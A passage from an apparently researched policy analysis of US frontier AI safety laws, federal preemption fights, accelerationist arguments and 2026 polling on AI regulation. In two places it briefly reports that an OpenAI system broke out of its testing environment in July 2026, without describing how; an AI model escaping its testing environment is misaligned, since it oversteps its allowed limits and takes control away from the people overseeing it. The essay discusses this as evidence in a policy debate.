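A similar bill failed in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 used the same computing threshold and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia, also a Republican, still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists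 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed. In its 2025 form, SB 813 resembled Ball's proposal for private bodies that certify developers that volunteer, while AB 1405 set up a state register of AI auditors. Measures like these help an auditing profession develop, but they burden developers much less than a duty to pass an audit would.

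### Rules on the uses of AI

Laws that regulate how people use AI, as Newsom's veto message had urged, have since had more trouble than laws on frontier developers.

Colorado's 2024 law, the best-known American example, imposed duties on both the developers of AI systems and the businesses that used them for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state rewrote the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

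The European Union made a similar retreat. Its AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and another for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and its powers to enforce those rules took effect in August 2026.

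Rules on uses of AI affect many more businesses than frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers. A law on automated hiring or lending, for example, can reach employers and banks in every legislator's district. These businesses already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations, so they should find it easier to organise than Olson's argument suggests for such a large group.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the frontier laws require less. Colorado and the EU retreated from duties that would have changed how businesses worked, and no American state has yet tried to enforce anything as demanding against frontier developers. Broad AI laws can also still pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed one in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association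 (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

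The sponsors moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's text is stricter than any of the state laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

It starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds duties as developers get bigger. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, plus an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess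 them continuously and report at least every six months.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which goes well beyond an Illinois audit. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the developer would still make this judgement first, when deciding whether to release the model, and has a strong incentive to release it.

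The bill also closes the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

Its strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The final version of SB 1047 had nothing comparable. But the provision would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from using other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

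In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

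This preemption has no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation also pointed out that it would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this complaint. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, and the biggest would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take the work.

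In *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but he expected it to be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Trahan published a new summary that replaced the ban on state rules with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not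 released the full text by the end of November.

A federal floor can be hard to apply. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but imposed smaller fines, someone would have to decide whether the state law was more protective overall.

Winning enough votes will be harder still. From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass the bill without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported the bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Letting stronger state laws stand probably makes the bill more attractive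 to Democrats and safety groups, but it removes the main thing that Republicans and the industry were to get in exchange.

### Why did OpenAI ask for national rules?

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. The call could reflect real concern, a wish to replace state laws with one federal law, or a hope that regulation would burden competitors.

Its timing gives some support to the first explanation. In July, an advanced OpenAI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", as Representative Erin Houchin put it when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. After its safeguards failed in public, OpenAI may well have become more worried about the technology. It also has a reason to look responsible and to help shape a law that it now expects Congress to write.

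A preference for a single federal law fits OpenAI's record better. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted comparable federal or European commitments as compliant with state law. SB 53 granted a small part of this by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme if the state approves the scheme.

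In December, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made the industry's usual case for a single law. He told a panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", Keith reports. But the state frontier laws are quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A company that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. Preemption would therefore save OpenAI little under the current laws. It would be more valuable as protection against future states that, like Illinois, add something new.

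There is less evidence that OpenAI wants to burden smaller rivals, at least through the FRONTIER Act. The bill's heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers, almost certainly including OpenAI, while a start-up with a small budget would face few or none of them. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law would be unlikely to start covering small firms as training became cheaper. A licensing scheme with a low threshold would keep out competitors much more effectively.

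OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 suggests that it does not reject all state action. Its response to Trahan's rewrite, including any amendments it requests, will be better evidence of its motives than either that support or its call for regulation. A company that mainly wanted binding safety rules could accept a federal minimum that states may exceed, but one that mainly wanted a single set of rules would have little reason to support it.

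### A necessary price or cheap legitimacy?

Safety advocates can defend the weaker laws as the most they could get, since neither Newsom nor Hochul would accept a prohibition on dangerous releases. If California's advocates had insisted on liability again in 2025, Newsom would probably have vetoed that bill too.

The less flattering view is that developers gave up almost nothing and can now say that the government regulates them. SB 53's own findings support this view. They state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, so the law mostly made compulsory what those companies already did. It still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly drop its framework, and one that never had a framework must write one. But the burden is small compared with the benefit of being seen as regulated, particularly if Congress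 later uses modest rules as a reason to override the states.

Later bills were stronger, which suggests that the weak laws did not satisfy the demand for regulation. Illinois added audits less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act proposed continuous verification and a federal power to stop a model. Passing a mild law seems to have given other legislators a tested text to copy and extend. But it may not have caused the stricter bills, since AI systems became more capable in the meantime and the July incident alarmed members of both parties.

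None of the state laws has restored liability or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Those provisions could cost a developer the most after a disaster, and their loss looks more lasting than the loss of audits. Conceding audits may even have been unnecessary. California dropped them from SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill reached Governor Newsom, and the following May no member of the Illinois House voted against requiring them.

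## What do opponents of AI restriction argue, and how did that become federal policy?

While California, New York and Illinois were writing safety laws, the White House was trying to override state rules on AI. Its reasons closely matched those of some investors and engineers who had argued since 2022 that slowing AI would do more harm than AI itself, a view called accelerationism. Its best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later led the campaign against SB 1047. He argued for it in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on his firm's website, and again that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

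### Delay costs lives and growth

Andreessen expects AI to help prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes in the manifesto that any slowdown will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

Fortune (2023) replied that hardly anyone wanted to slow AI in medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The first point is only partly right, because a pause on the most capable general-purpose models would also slow the medical researchers who use them. The second is stronger, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. But if the same delay cut the chance of human extinction by one-twentieth of a percentage point, it would save 4 million of the world's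 8 billion people on average.

Andreessen would leave extinction out of that sum, since he thinks the danger is imaginary. His argument about lives therefore depends on his argument about risk. It also applies mainly to pauses and bans, because a law like SB 53, which makes developers publish documents, would hardly delay a new drug.

His argument about growth relies on the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, most of the economic loss from slowing it down would fall on the public, and companies that lobby against restrictions would also be protecting their customers. But a company that receives a small share of the benefits probably also bears a small share of the damage when something goes badly wrong, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents. Nordhaus's finding is at least as good an argument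 for subsidizing useful AI as for leaving dangerous AI unregulated.

Industry estimates of the growth at stake are weak evidence. CCIA, the technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reported that about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relied on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

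### Regulation protects incumbents

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen uses a story that economists tell about Prohibition to describe supporters of AI restriction. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it immoral, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the financial reforms of 2010.

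The fight over SB 1047 counts against this prediction, since Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm. Andreessen also counts paid safety researchers as bootleggers. By that test, an investor in AI start-ups is a bootlegger too, and neither person's income shows whether a model is dangerous.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House for part of 2025, makes a more careful case against a central AI regulator. Ball agrees that companies often shape the rules that govern them, partly because officials depend on them for technical knowledge. But he notes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against their competitors. He worries more about teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. A single regulator with broad powers, he argues, would give all of them one place to press for limits, such as requiring a licensed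 professional to review an AI system's work.

He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. Both parties support export controls on advanced chips, but the bureau that enforces them is short of money and uses outdated computer systems.

These are good reasons not to create a general AI agency, but they are weaker against a law limited to catastrophic risk, which would give lawyers and publishers little to lobby for. Ball himself does not want to leave developers alone. He thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse, which Andreessen's essays barely consider. He points out that if criminals used an AI system to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would be chasing each case while the developer had little duty to prevent the next one.

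### China will not wait

Guzman (2023) reported that Andreessen ended his June essay by urging the West to achieve "absolute global dominance" in AI. Andreessen summed up the contest with China as "We win, they lose." If China will build powerful AI anyway, the United States loses influence over the technology by holding back, and does not make it safer.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. If safety work slowed an American developer by 1%, the developer would lose about a week over two years.

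Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that China's government can redirect money very quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity, so its current lack of interest in superhuman AI may not last. This is a reason to distrust estimates of America's lead, but it doesn't show that testing or disclosure reduces that lead by much. The China argument is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone, and advocates of a pause can answer it only with an agreement that China would join and others could verify.

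The Trump administration has not consistently treated the race with China as decisive. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Good chips would help a Chinese developer far more than publishing a safety report in California would hurt an American one. Krishnan disagrees with Alexander, but he also describes as motivated reasoning the claim that America must sell China its best chips to win.

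### The harms are speculative

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He asks what testable hypothesis people with this fear have, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He adds in the manifesto that excessive caution also has victims, and blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power.

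But a program can do damage without being alive if it takes harmful steps while carrying out a task. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment. The incident is far from proof that AI could cause human extinction, but it shows that developers can lose control of a system, a possibility Andreessen had dismissed as superstition.

His demand for a test was fair in 2023. But it is an odd reason to oppose the laws that states have since passed, because the safety frameworks they require must explain how a developer would recognise a dangerous model. If there is little evidence, required testing is one way to get more.

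### The argument from physics

A stranger version of the case comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the name to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July his newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy. It claims that life does this well, intelligent life better, and markets better still, so people should follow the "will of the universe" and build greater intelligence as fast as they can.

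The conclusion does not follow. Cancer also obeys the laws of physics, and nobody thinks that doctors should help it along.

The notes contain a better argument, about the limits of government control. Governments learn about the economy late and imperfectly, and they act on models much simpler than the economy itself. Their rules also reduce variety. The notes cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. Fewer experiments should therefore mean slower progress.

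This argument resembles Hayek's case against central planning, and it is a sensible warning about detailed rules for ordinary software. But it does not apply to a disaster large enough to kill everyone, because selection works by eliminating failures and needs survivors who can learn from them, as companies can learn from a bad chatbot.

The notes also express no special loyalty to biological life, and Verdon's wing of the movement expects intelligence to move into other materials as it spreads to the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that machines will serve people, but he put Beff Jezos first on the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

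### How far was it a backlash?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Days later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long researched AI risk, wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should be willing to enforce a ban by bombing data centres that broke it. Andreessen's June essay was partly a response to such proposals. He described people worried about AI risk as an apocalypse cult and accused them of already calling for violence.

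He also called them "doomers", a word he applied not only to Yudkowsky but also to people worried about hate speech, misinformation or lost jobs. Such a broad label makes someone who wants companies to publish test results sound like an ally of someone who would bomb a data centre.

Opponents of AI restriction used Sam Bankman-Fried for the same purpose, although one donor's crimes are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. He had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that provided much of the early money for AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the next year. Molly White writes in *Effective obfuscation* that his rise and fall was how people outside Silicon Valley first heard of the movement. Andreessen mentioned him among the cult's wealthy donors. In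 November 2025 the spokesman for Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, was still invoking the movement, telling Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was acting for effective altruists.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's top adviser on AI, revived the bootlegger charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of stoking fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning control of the rules by the companies they govern. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. The charge fits SB 53 badly, because the law spares small developers most of its duties and so is a poor way to shut them out. Anthropic could still gain something from the law, because it requires Anthropic's large rivals to publish what Anthropic was already publishing.

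The ideas behind the backlash to the pause letter are older than the letter, which gave an existing resentment of technology's critics a new target. E/acc began ten months before the letter, and Andreessen's list of enemies includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the "trust and safety" teams that moderate social media. He wrote in June that the fight over what AI is allowed to say would matter far more than the one over social media censorship.

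### Into the White House

Accelerationists did not start out as a Republican faction. When Andreessen published the manifesto in October 2023, he was about to attend an AI forum held by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). He later backed Trump. The Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires prompted the change. If so, AI policy was not his only motive.

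Two weeks after the manifesto, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order was easy to adopt and to revoke because each step needed only a president's signature.

Opponents found state laws harder to block. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the year's main budget bill, which was exempt from the filibuster. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

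That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. The turning point came when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a five-year compromise she had negotiated with him because she thought it would leave children unprotected. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill.

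Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) adds that other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants. Trump justified the order as necessary to keep pace with China.

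An executive order cannot repeal a state law, an objection that Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group EPIC, raised the same week. From the other side of the debate, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, likewise said in May 2026 that preemption authority ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

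The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement, Broadband Breakfast reports. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress never said so. But the state law must conflict with a federal one, and Congress has passed no general law on AI.

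Federal threats have had some effect without any court ruling. The White House's letter helped stop the Utah bill. The effect of the Justice Department's lawsuit in Colorado is harder to judge, because businesses had been fighting the law there since 2024. New York and Illinois enacted their laws regardless.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 several leading AI executives were themselves urging caution. Trump responded that he would never "stifle" AI and that the country would not slow down. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that under the accord each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot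 be enforced in court.

By agreeing to audits, the signatories accepted more than strict accelerationists would. If the dangers of AI were as fanciful as Andreessen claimed in 2023, an auditor would have little to check. The administration still refused to compel companies to keep their promises, though compulsion matters most when a promise is expensive to keep.

### The conservative split

Many of the people who stopped preemption were Trump supporters. Some objected on constitutional principle. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else". Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that an executive order "can't block states" and promised to continue regulating. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the order unenforceable and complained that it alienated the president's base.

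Others object to what AI might do to families. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it, Sacks, represented "Big Tech". Toscano wanted the president to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. These groups worry about jobs, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and lonely young men who turn to machines for company. Few of them share Yudkowsky's fears, so calling them "doomers" does little to discredit them.

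The administration has tried to win them over. Sacks said that it would not go after state laws protecting children online, and the industry began to advertise a national standard as a way to protect children. This has not persuaded Republicans like Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill. In June 2026, he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption in the House draft. They warned that technology companies would use such a clause in court to get state measures struck down, Broadband Breakfast reports.

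The accelerationist view had thus won over the president and his agencies by December 2026, but not Congress. Industry usually wants to stop bills, so it benefits from veto points. For preemption, however, the companies need a new federal law, and their opponents only have to block it. In 2025 a handful of Republican senators could do that even in a budget bill that could not be filibustered.

The Democratic victories in November made preemption harder both in Congress and in the states, where the party gained six governorships, for a total of 30. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

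## What does the American public want, and how firmly?

Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, a view at odds with Trump's promise never to "stifle" it. Large majorities also want the government to make AI companies meet safety standards. Support for pauses and bans is less firm, because it depends on what alternative the pollster offers. Voters have also ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns.

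### Four polls from September 2026

Pollsters asked in four national polls that month whether AI development should slow down. The AP-NORC results are from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and the Reuters/Ipsos results are from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The CBS/YouGov results are from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and the Data for Progress results are from Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

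| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it, but very few would stop it completely |
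| Data for Progress | Published in early September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Nearly a third of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, so a lot of people have no settled view on slowing AI. Only about 7% were undecided in the Data for Progress poll, perhaps because it described a specific bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

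Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but they care more about safety if they can't have both. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers, the two priorities that *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts first. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important, while 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world.

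### Has opinion changed?

At least two of the September polls followed a run of unusual news. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed reports that AI companies themselves wanted a slowdown.

But many Americans thought AI was moving too fast before that news. In February, 63% of adults said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

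The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since, with 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

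Other measures have moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% to 47% in two years. Pew also found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

General concern about AI was therefore about as high when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 as when Illinois passed its audit law in 2026. A change in concern can't explain much of why one bill failed and the other passed.

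### How wording changes the answer

In March 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development" of AI, and 44% were optimistic while 41% were pessimistic. Two months later the Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society, and 51% were pessimistic while 25% were optimistic. Differences in the samples and answer options may explain some of the gap, but a person can also expect the technology to improve and society to suffer. In the Blue Rose survey, 57% also said AI was moving too fast.

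Questions about speed can also sound similar but measure different things. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That measures surprise, and people could give the same answer whether they were pleased or frightened by the pace.

The Data for Progress question combined a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and resists attempts to shut it down, with a temporary pause on advanced AI until Congress had set up a regulator. Voters might judge these proposals differently, so the 68% who supported the package may include people who wanted only the ban, and the 25% who opposed it may include people who would have accepted the pause alone.

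Building a condition into the question can also raise support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% felt nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Disagreeing meant accepting superhuman AI without proof of safety. The question did not specify who would judge the proof or what people would give up while they waited, and these are the points on which agreement would be hardest to reach in a real pause.

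Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 worded their polls to their advantage in 2024. Supporters described the bill as requiring safety tests and found large majorities for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which campaigned against the bill, described heavy fines on small start-ups and found more people against it than for it. The Chamber's description was further from the text, since the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Most Californians had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll mainly measured reactions to its own summary.

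### Standards, a ban or nothing

One way to deal with this problem is to make people choose between policies. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, did so in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

The survey compared three main options. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping people make bioweapons or escaping human control. A temporary ban would stop systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. With no regulation, users alone would be responsible for any illegal activity. The institute also compared two ways of reviewing models and two ways of setting standards.

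| Choice offered | For the first | For the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Of the same people, 82% agreed with a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That statement is narrower than the ban, which would cover any system more powerful than today's, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody mentions the drawbacks.

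Data for Progress measured support for a pause against doing nothing, the comparison most favourable to a pause. Few of the 68% who supported a pause would necessarily prefer the Sanders-Casar bill to something like the FRONTIER Act. In the institute's survey, 21% picked a ban over standards, so at most 21% could have had a ban as their first choice.

The result for mandatory standards has a weakness too. When policies range from lenient to strict, a middle option usually wins every head-to-head comparison, because people at each end prefer it to the opposite extreme. Mandatory standards could include a law as mild as SB 53 or one as strict as the FRONTIER Act, so the survey can't show which of them voters want.

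"No regulation" is also a weak alternative to compare regulation with, since even the White House has asked Congress for a national standard, though a "minimally burdensome" one. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to the real dispute, because the accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Respondents still preferred required review by 65% to 22%.

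The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, and the 4.2-point margin of error does not account for any differences between those people and everyone else. But the institute reports that YouGov repeated some of the questions in 2023 and got similar answers. The institute also tested eight versions of the question about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for standards rather than no regulation.

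Other pollsters have found much the same demand for rules. Between February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little while 8% said too much. People also expect the technology industry to share responsibility for AI. In a Fox News poll, 54% of voters said the industry should bear a great deal of that responsibility, and 51% said the same of the federal government.

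Preempting state laws was the least popular proposal the AI Policy Institute tested. Only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. While 70% would let states act, that includes 50% who would allow it only until Congress passes a law and 20% who would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Annenberg found that 52% want the federal government to take the lead. Many voters might therefore accept a federal law that replaced state rules, if it also regulated AI.

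### Data centres

About as many Americans oppose local data centres as support safety rules, at least when pollsters ask simple questions. In a Gallup survey in May 2026, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In NBC's exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed a new one, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

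Support for a ban falls when people can choose regulation instead. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centre. However, the regulated option also included worker retraining and other job protections, which the state frontier laws do not provide.

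The institute overstates support when it says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a choice between a regulated and an unregulated data centre, with no option to refuse both. When people could refuse both, fewer than half chose the regulated one.

People can also oppose a data centre without fearing advanced AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says voters worry most about higher electricity prices. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres also stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. If prices matter most, a company could win over opponents by paying for its own power supply, without reducing the risks from frontier models.

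### Party and age

Republican voters are much closer to Democrats than to the White House on safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% and 77% supported mandatory standards. The parties differed most on export controls, a hard limit that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar proposal, even though its sponsors are two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

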